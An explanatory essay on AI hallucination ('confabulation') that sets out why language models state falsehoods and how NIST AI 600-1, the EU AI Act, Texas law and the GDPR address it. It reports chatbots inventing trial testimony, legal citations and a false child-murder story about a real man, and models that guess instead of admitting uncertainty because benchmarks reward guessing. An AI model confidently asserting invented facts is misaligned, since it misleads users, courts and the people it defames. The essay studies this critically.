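# Confabulation in AI governance frameworks: NIST AI 600-1, the EU AI Act and consumer protection law

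## What hallucination is and why it is hard to regulate

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text to produce text of their own. They sometimes state false things fluently and with confidence. Most people call this hallucination, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and guidance, calls it confabulation. Regulators are concerned because people act on what the models produce, often without checking it.

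One such case reached the New Mexico Supreme Court in 2026. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, and used it to summarise the proceedings. The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, apparently including a description of the gunman's dark pants and white shirt, The Jerusalem Post reported in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The court fined Aarons $5,000 in September. Invented case law is more common. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers over a brief that cited legal authorities an AI system had made up.

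### Three kinds of error

An invented court decision in a legal brief is a false statement about the world. A reader cannot tell from the brief alone that the case does not exist and has to search a legal database to find out.

Aarons' summary also departed from the text he had supplied, so anyone with the transcript could have found the error by comparing the two. This kind of error is therefore easier to prevent, at least in principle. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) see no clear statistical reason why it must occur, since a filter that can check the output against the source can reject the faulty versions.

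A model can also give contradictory answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A reader who doesn't know Kalai's birthday can tell that at least two of the answers are wrong by comparing them, but an ordinary user sees only one.

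These errors overlap, as they did in Aarons' brief, but they can also occur separately. A summary that adds a true fact from elsewhere departs from its source without stating anything false, and a faithful summary of a mistaken document repeats the mistake. Any rule that requires "correct" output therefore has to specify whether the output must match its source, the facts or both.

### How training produces false statements

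Developers build a chatbot in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts text well, which means giving high probability to the words that come next. During post-training, they turn the model into an assistant and often try to reduce hallucination.

Predicting text well is a different goal from making true statements. Kalai and Vempala, whose paper NIST cites, illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like it, so a good predictor should treat them as likely. But nearly all such sentences that a program makes up will be false.

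Their theorem quantifies this for arbitrary facts, meaning those that no rule would let anyone work out, such as who ate what on which day. It rests on an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Under this estimate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next fact drawn will be new. If that share is 20%, new text from the same source will state an unseen fact about 20% of the time, and a model whose probabilities match real text must produce unseen statements about as often. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all the unseen statements the model produces will be false.

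The condition that the probabilities match is called calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole statements: among those a model produces with a given probability, the average frequency in real text should equal that probability. In its simplest form their bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is:

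hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible false statements) − 7 ÷ √(number of training documents)

For large training sets and for facts that are easy to get wrong, the last two terms are tiny.

The proof assumes that:

- the documents are independent draws from a source that does not change;
- each contains at most one fact, and every fact in them is true;
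- false statements vastly outnumber true ones;
- no unseen statement looks likelier to be true than any other;
- the model writes without a prompt.

Most of these idealisations should favour the model, because they are meant to show that hallucination appears even with perfect data. Kalai and Vempala concede, though, that some real-world complications, such as several facts in one document, might lower the rate. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out how limited the framework's notion of truth is. A "fact" is whatever the source of the training documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that a separate definition of fact would leave their results unchanged. The theorem therefore still holds, but a court or regulator cannot use its notion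 of a fact as a test of truth.

The bound also fails to explain the best-known hallucinations. References to books and articles usually appear many times in training data, so statistics alone does not force a model to invent them. The same is probably true of court decisions that later opinions cite, though Kalai and Vempala do not discuss those. They suspect that invented references have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data, and think changes to pretraining might fix the problem.

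The 2025 paper, by Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors, covers more ground. It brings in prompts and the possibility of abstention, where a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Its central step is to compare writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and use the model itself to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

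error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones cannot reliably write true ones. This argument makes weaker assumptions than the earlier paper did. The training data must still be free of errors, but the model has to be calibrated only at the threshold used to sort true from false. Pretraining tends to produce this calibration, because a model that was miscalibrated at the threshold could improve its predictions by simple rescaling.

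For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated model's minimum error rate is close to the share of training examples that are the only mention of a fact. Suppose a model trains on a billion examples stating birthdays, and a fifth of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the correction terms in the 2025 theorem add up to about one percentage point, so a calibrated model will give a false date at least 19% of the time.

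Some errors do not involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Better models eliminate such errors, and no theorem rules this out. Falsehoods in training data also cause errors.

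### Why guessing survives post-training

Neither paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to any question neither can answer. The bound does not constrain this system because it is not calibrated to ordinary text. Hallucination is inevitable only in models that predict text well and have had no training beyond pretraining. Developers can later train a model to abstain, so they could comply with a law that forbade all false statements, but such a law would reward products that hardly ever answer.

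In practice, developers have had a reason to train models to guess when unsure. They compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this grading, abstaining never scores better than guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way.

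"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state a confidence threshold in their instructions and penalise wrong answers accordingly. At a 90% threshold, a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. The paper recommends changing the established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while the main ones still reward guessing. Search tools do not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

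The mathematics here is simple and assumes a test-taker that knows the grading scheme and maximises its expected score. The paper argues that chasing benchmark scores leads real models to guess, but it does not measure how much of their guessing this explains. Recent results suggest that developers have considerable control over guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer on 92% of the questions it failed to get right, against 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, and that the improvement did not reduce accuracy.

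Scoring has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same complaint about grading when it launched its AA-Omniscience test, which penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, the firm's overall ranking of models now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on that test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. This creates some incentive to abstain, but accuracy still counts for twice as much.

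No one has a principled way to set the penalty for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues say it would ideally reflect the likely harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. Regulators face the same difficulty because a single model may give film trivia to one person and drug doses to another.

### Accuracy and hallucination rate

Accuracy here means the share of outputs that are correct by a stated measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields including law, health and software engineering, and defines accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

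Two models can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in how often they mislead. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting. At the start of November 2026, the lowest rate on the firm's list was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Between those dates, the firm dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. The table applies both rates to 1,000 questions, assuming for comparison that each model gets 600 right.

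| | With GPT-6 Astra's rate | With Gemini 4 Argon's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (assumed) | 600 | 600 |
| False answers | 204 | 16 |
| Abstentions and partial answers | 196 | 384 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 51% | 4% |
| Correct minus false, per 100 questions | 40 | 58 |

A rule that set a minimum accuracy would treat these two models alike, although one gives almost thirteen times as many false answers. Real models also rank differently depending on the measure. On that November list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 came third.

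A cap on the hallucination rate would have the opposite weakness, because a model that always abstained would score zero. The rate can also overstate the danger of a knowledgeable model. A model that answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, answered 51 incorrectly and abstained on the other 49 would have a hallucination rate of 51%, despite giving only 51 false answers.

A model's reported hallucination rate depends on who measures it and how. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but Fortune (2026) found that the company lowered the figure the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. Both figures are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis reported for the same model. A single percentage in an advertisement or a compliance file therefore means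 little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

AA-Omniscience would not have flagged Aarons' summary, because it tests recall, not fidelity to a document. Artificial Analysis also runs a test on legal work that comes closer to testing fidelity. It checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to any that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

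NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, is a voluntary framework of suggested actions. The EU's AI Act is product regulation that sets binding accuracy requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, so it covers what a company tells customers about its chatbot's reliability.

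## NIST AI 600-1: confabulation as a named risk

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It directed the Commerce Department, to which NIST belongs, to extend NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. NIST released the new document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), on 26 July 2024. It has the same main title as the older framework, so it is best known by its subtitle, "Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile", or its number, AI 600-1.

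The original framework dates from January 2023 and is voluntary. It sorts the work of managing AI risks into four functions:

- Govern: setting policies, assigning responsibilities and deciding how much risk to accept.
- Map: working out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
- Measure: testing the system and tracking its risks.
- Manage: responding to those risks, monitoring the system in use and withdrawing it if necessary.

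Each function has numbered subcategories, and the Profile lists suggested actions under some of them. For example, MS-2.5-003 is the third action under Measure 2.5, which concerns whether a system is valid and reliable. NIST tagged each action with one or more of twelve risks, one of which is Confabulation.

The public working group that helped NIST write the Profile concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from). NIST acknowledges that the Profile's actions mainly address these subjects. This emphasis limits what the Profile offers on confabulation, because provenance methods such as digital watermarks can show that a model wrote a summary but not that the summary is right.

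### What counts as confabulation

NIST AI 600-1 uses "confabulation" for cases in which generative AI systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content in response to prompts". The term also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts the model's earlier statements in the same context. The invented testimony in Stephen Aarons' brief would qualify as confabulation.

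The definition covers errors of any severity, from a misspelled street name to an invented cancer diagnosis. Omissions are harder to classify. A summary that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy may contain no false sentence, and whether it "diverges" from the record is open to interpretation.

NIST calls confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", since these models approximate the statistical patterns of their training data. The same process can produce both accurate and inaccurate text. NIST considers the problem particularly relevant to long, open-ended answers and to fields that require expertise or knowledge of the context. It also says that confabulations about legal matters were pervasive in the leading models of the time. In images, audio and video, users may want invented content.

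This explanation predates Kalai and colleagues' 2025 work on why models guess. None of the suggested actions involves measuring how often a model abstains. The closest is GV-3.2-003, under which an organisation sets criteria for the kinds of queries its application should refuse, but that action is not tagged Confabulation.

A model may also invent reasoning or citations that appear to support its answer. NIST warns that these can mislead people further, because an answer with logical steps and references looks as though someone has checked it. NIST also acknowledges that the scale and impact of confabulation are difficult to estimate because the effects of generative AI vary so widely.

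Confabulation usually causes harm only when someone believes the false output, but NIST treats excessive trust in AI as a separate risk, "Human-AI Configuration". This category includes automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to automated systems. NIST says this bias can make confabulation more dangerous. Four of the actions tagged Confabulation are also tagged Human-AI Configuration. An organisation that looks only at confabulation may therefore improve its model but overlook how its staff use it.

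### What the suggested actions cover

A count of the Profile's tables gives 212 suggested actions, of which 18 carry the Confabulation tag.

| Function | Suggested actions | Tagged Confabulation |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 3 |
| Map | 39 | 0 |
| Measure | 72 | 10 |
| Manage | 43 | 5 |
| Total | 212 | 18 |

Some published summaries give a much higher total number of actions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) puts the total at over 400. That figure probably comes from the earlier draft, which had more than 400 actions according to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*.

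The Confabulation tag is a poor guide to what an organisation should do about false output. Under MP-2.3-001, an organisation compares output with known correct data, and under MP-2.3-003 it uses fact-checking techniques. MS-2.5-005 includes verifying that the data behind retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, is grounded. All three defend against confabulation, but NIST tagged them only Information Integrity. MG-3.2-005, which includes filters against false content, also lacks the Confabulation tag.

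Information Integrity is a reasonable tag for these actions, since NIST's description of it includes accuracy and verification. But an action can carry several tags, so NIST could have added Confabulation too. A reader who filters by Confabulation will miss the most direct checks on whether output is true. Filtering by Information Integrity returns about 70 actions, many of them about provenance.

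Only four suggested actions carry the Confabulation tag alone. MS-2.5-003 covers checking the sources and citations in a system's output, and MG-4.1-004 covers techniques for finding cases where the model fails. The other two, GV-4.1-001 and MS-2.9-001, mostly concern explainability, or working out why a model produced a particular output. One such method, removing words from the input to see how the output changes, may help an engineer find the cause of an error but does not establish whether a statement is true.

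### A patient-record tool under the Profile

NIST's example of harm is a confabulated summary of patient records that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. The table shows how six of the tagged actions would apply to a hospital that buys a summarising tool.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the hospital must decide |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds and review them before approving use | Which errors count and how many are acceptable |
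| MS-2.5-003 | Check sources and citations before and after release | How many summaries to check |
| MS-4.2-002 | Evaluate the tool in real-world scenarios | How long to run a trial and what counts as a pass |
| MG-4.1-002 | Monitor for confabulation after release | How often to take samples, and how large |
| MG-4.3-002 | Record reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts | What counts as a near-miss |
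| MG-3.2-009 | Retrain or withdraw models that perform outside defined limits | Where the limit lies and how fast to act |

If the hospital accepts a serious error in at most one summary in 200, a tool that writes 400 summaries a day can average two serious errors daily and stay within the limit. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that limit, the hospital would have to check 598 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors. If staff checked only 100, a tool that made a serious error in one summary out of 50 would still have a 13% chance of showing none.

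None of these figures comes from NIST. Another hospital could accept one serious error in 20 summaries, check ten summaries, and still say that it had set a threshold and reviewed it.

MS-2.5-003 is useful if the tool links each statement to a page of the patient's record. The reviewer must still read the page, because it may not support the statement. If the tool provides no links, there are no citations to check, and the hospital would have to compare the summaries with the records. MP-2.3-001 describes this kind of check but does not carry the Confabulation tag.

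A trial on the wards could reveal problems that a test on tidy sample records would miss, such as scanned letters and notes that disagree with each other. It could also show whether busy doctors open the original record or rely on the summary. If doctors log three errors in 12,000 summaries, the apparent error rate is one in 4,000, but it may be that low only because they rarely check. The hospital therefore needs to check random samples of summaries as well as collect reports.

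MG-3.2-009 then connects the results to a decision. A hospital that buys its tool from a supplier probably cannot retrain the underlying model, so it can realistically only demand a fix, restrict the tool's use or withdraw it. NIST recognises that actions relevant to a developer may not be relevant to an organisation that deploys someone else's system, and leaves each organisation to work out which apply.

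### The dispute over the word

NIST reports in a footnote that some commenters object that the terms "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to AI. NIST counts this anthropomorphism as a risk in its own right.

"Confabulation" is open to the same objection, because it is a clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation? Neuroanatomy as metaphor in Large Language Models*, nevertheless prefer it to "hallucination". A hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, and a language model does not perceive anything. A patient who confabulates fills a gap with plausible material, which is at least closer to what a model does.

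*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) rejects both "hallucination" and "confabulation". It argues that these terms make false output look like a special malfunction, when the model produces true and false statements in the same way and without concern for truth. It proposes "bullshit" instead, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. NIST's account of the cause supports the paper's main point, since it also attributes accurate and inaccurate output to one statistical process. But "bullshit" still partly describes the model in human terms, because we normally attribute indifference to people.

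The disagreement matters in practice when people use the same word for different errors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. Their method puts the same question to a model several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary. It would probably flag the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. It would not flag a mistake that the model had learned from its training data and repeated every time, although that is a confabulation under NIST's definition. A hospital whose supplier promises to detect confabulations should ask which definition the supplier uses.

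### Voluntary guidance without limits

The Profile is open to criticism because it is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate. An organisation can ignore it without penalty, or follow it and choose a limit that its product already meets.

Defenders of the Profile usually argue that how much error is tolerable depends on the use. NIST intends the Profile to apply across sectors and expects each organisation to adapt it to its own legal requirements, resources and tolerance for risk.

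Measurement problems also make it hard to set a fixed limit. NIST describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature and warns that existing tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use. For example, a model that passes a professional licensing exam may not be reliable in that profession. A national limit based on such tests could give false assurance. NIST is still working on evaluation methods and invited comments until 6 October 2026 on a new framework for evaluating AI systems.

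These are good reasons not to impose one number on every product, but they do not justify omitting numbers. NIST could have given worked examples for particular uses, or explained how many outputs an organisation must check to support a claimed error rate. It could also have suggested that organisations publish the limits they choose. MG-4.2-001 suggests publishing performance reports, but it does not mention limits and is tagged only for harmful bias. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy metrics. Without such disclosure, a patient or regulator cannot tell whether a threshold is demanding or token.

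The Profile is most useful in practice as a checklist. It gives a hospital's safety team grounds to ask who approved the tool, on what evidence, and what would cause the hospital to withdraw it, though the team must find the answers itself.

### Legal standing since 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) reported the revocation to Congress. The revocation removed the instruction that had led to the Profile, but NIST did not withdraw the Profile. In June 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still listed it as a resource for organisations.

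NIST is revising the framework that underlies AI 600-1, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In July 2025, the White House used its *2025 AI Action Plan* to tell NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its Action Plan tasks in a March presentation. By August, the framework's online edition carried a notice that a revised version was in progress.

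The instruction concerns the framework, not the Profile, and does not mention confabulation. But if NIST applied the same changes to the Profile, it would have to rewrite parts of the section on information integrity, which describes how confabulation can spread misinformation. The Profile tags fact-checking and comparison with correct data as Information Integrity actions. NIST could keep these actions by retagging them as Confabulation, which would also make them easier to find.

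The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives the Profile a limited legal role by naming it in a defence for companies and other defendants. *Texas 89th Legislature*, by the law firm Jackson Walker, summarises the defence as protection for a defendant that "substantially complied" with the Profile.

The statute's wording is narrower. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through means such as feedback, testing or an internal review process. The Profile matters only for internal review, where the defendant must also substantially comply with its most recent version or with another recognised risk management framework. A company that finds the violation through testing can use the defence without following any framework. If the attorney general finds the violation first, following the Profile does not by itself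 provide this defence.

The Act also does not prohibit false output as such. Its prohibitions, codified in the Texas Legislature's chapter *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), include encouraging self-harm or crime, intentional unlawful discrimination, certain sexual content and social scoring by government bodies. A hospital would not violate the chapter merely because its tool invented a diagnosis.

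The hospital might violate a different provision, which requires health care providers to tell patients about any use of AI in relation to their treatment. In an emergency, providers may do so later. If an internal review found that staff had failed to make this disclosure, compliance with the Profile could help the hospital's defence. That defence applies only to penalty actions that the state attorney general brings under the Act, so it would not protect the hospital from a patient's malpractice claim.

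The attorney general must give a defendant 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be cured, with daily penalties for continued violations. The Act does not define substantial compliance, and NIST did not write the Profile as a compliance test, so a court would have to decide how many of the 212 actions matter and whether a hospital complies if it sets a very lenient threshold.

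Changes at NIST could complicate the Texas reference further. Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications. In November NIST (2026) issued a draft on attacks against machine learning systems as an "SI Report", numbered in a new series. If NIST renamed the Profile in the same way, a court might have to decide whether the new document was the "most recent version" of the one the statute names. Defendants would face less risk because they could rely on another recognised framework instead.

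A separate Texas measure, *S.B. No. 1964*, requires a code of ethics for state agencies and local governments to include guidance that aligns with AI RMF 1.0. Because the measure names that version, these bodies could remain tied to the 2023 framework after NIST replaces it, while companies that want the Profile-based defence must keep up with the latest edition.

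## Accuracy in the EU AI Act and data protection law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. Its accuracy requirement applies to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. The second is systems that are products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products, if the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

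### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. One test before launch is therefore not enough, because a tool that passed in January may perform differently in June if its provider has switched to a newer language model. Providers must also declare each system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

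The Act neither defines accuracy nor sets a minimum level. A single figure would not suit every use. The European Commission points out that 99% accuracy may seem good but carries considerable risk when a facial recognition error can cast suspicion on an innocent person. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, a 0.1% error rate could mean 100 wrong results daily.

The Act relies on risk management rather than a set accuracy figure. Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have chosen in advance and that suit its purpose. Because the provider chooses the metric, it could declare a tool's accuracy without revealing how often the tool guesses when it should abstain.

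Like the EU AI Act, NIST's Profile lets the organisation set the accuracy threshold, but a provider that breaks the Act's rules faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside body to carry out the assessment. Providers of other Annex III systems, including benefits tools, do it themselves.

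### The unfinished accuracy standard

EU lawmakers expect technical standards to make "appropriate" more concrete. Standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. This presumption of conformity applies only to standards published in the EU's Official Journal, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the JRC, the Commission's research service.

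The European Commission included accuracy in its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to speed up the work, and they aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, reports only one harmonised standard published so far, on quality management.

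Work on the accuracy standard appears to have restarted. Accuracy and robustness were originally combined in a draft of Part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI. Comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body. By July, Part 2 dealt with transparency instead, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed no general accuracy standard among the main drafts that month. Accuracy then returned as Part 4, with a start date of 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body. The risk management standard is further along, as DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that a draft was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November.

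Part 4 may not settle how much error is tolerable. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as providing requirements and guidance not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a maximum error rate for benefits tools. A separate draft on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems may be more useful for language models. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the draft's German edition to September.

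People outside the standards bodies can see little of these choices. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for accuracy because a standard could in practice decide what counts as "appropriate", which the legislature left open.

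### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late.

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
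| Other existing systems | Only after a significant change in design |

"Existing" means on the market or in service before the rules for that group begin to apply. The new dates do not depend on the standards, so if the accuracy standard is still missing in December 2027, providers will have to justify their accuracy levels without it.

The European Union also narrowed how Article 15 applies to products. The article no longer covers machinery, but the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit Article 15 where the law governing the product protects people at least as well.

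### One falsehood in two settings

Suppose a country pays housing benefit to people with savings of up to €10,000. A language-model tool that assesses claims for the benefits office gives the limit as €5,000, and the office rejects a claimant who has €7,000. Another citizen with the same savings asks a general-purpose chatbot about the limit, gets the same wrong figure and never applies.

Assessing eligibility for public benefits is a listed high-risk use, so Article 15 covers the office's tool. The provider must have tested the tool and declared its accuracy. The office must assign someone to oversee it, tell claimants that it uses AI in such decisions and, on request, explain a decision based on the tool's output. One wrong answer does not prove a breach, because the Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy. If the tool was in service before December 2027 and its design has not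 changed significantly, its provider has until August 2030 to comply.

Article 15 does not cover the chatbot, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. The provider must make clear that people are dealing with an AI system, but this would not help the citizen notice that the limit is wrong. Her loss is also harder to detect than the claimant's, because she has no decision to appeal.

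Li, Yi and Chen (2026) object in *Accuracy paradox* that the Act enforces accuracy where oversight already exists but omits it where harm may be most acute. They list evaluating CVs among the unregulated tasks, which is a mistake if they mean software sold for recruitment, because Annex III covers that software. The gap is in general tools that people use informally for such tasks. If the benefits office adopted an ordinary chatbot to assess claims, it would change the system's purpose and could take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

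The limited scope can be defended on practical grounds. The provider of a benefits tool knows which rules the tool must get right and can test them. A chatbot's provider would have to choose which of many subjects to test, and a high average score could hide poor performance on housing benefit.

### What providers of general-purpose models owe

The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the model behind a chatbot. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. None of the duties requires the model's answers to be accurate, though the documentation could help the maker of a benefits tool learn about the model's weaknesses.

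Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Li and colleagues criticise the omission of hallucination from these four, but an appendix to the chapter lists it among the model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk.

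Signatories must therefore consider hallucination as a possible cause of large-scale harm, but the Code sets no specific limit on it. Invented safety instructions for a chemical plant might count as such a cause, but a misstated savings limit probably would not. Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards for these models, according to the European Parliament.

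### Personal data and the noyb complaints

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a separate accuracy duty, which has applied since 2018 and is not limited to high-risk systems. Organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. "Accurate" here describes a piece of information about a person, not the share of a system's outputs that are correct.

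The GDPR would not help the citizen who got the wrong savings limit, because a benefit rule is not personal data. It could help if a chatbot accused her of benefit fraud.

Noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has tested this duty in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block output about the complainant only by blocking other information about him too.

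A database stores a date of birth in a field, so an administrator can change it once and every later search returns the new date. A language model has no such field, only patterns spread across its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining could change those patterns but would not guarantee the right answer to every wording of the question. A filter leaves the model unchanged and can block true statements along with false ones. Connecting the chatbot to a search engine may correct the answer when it searches and finds a reliable source.

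The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much more serious error. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, it invented a story that he had murdered two of his children. The story included true details, such as the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model, and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

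Regulators have disagreed about whether language models contain personal data that can be corrected. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that the models do not store personal data, so people can demand correction of a chatbot's output but not of the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was more cautious in December 2024 and called for case-by-case assessment. Its ChatGPT taskforce had already concluded that warnings about unreliable answers are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

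The Austrian authority passed the 2024 complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI had made its Irish company responsible for ChatGPT in Europe. The Irish regulator received the complaint in September 2024 and told the news site TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still handling it. In the Norwegian case, noyb directed its complaint at OpenAI's US company, hoping that Norway's regulator would decide the matter itself.

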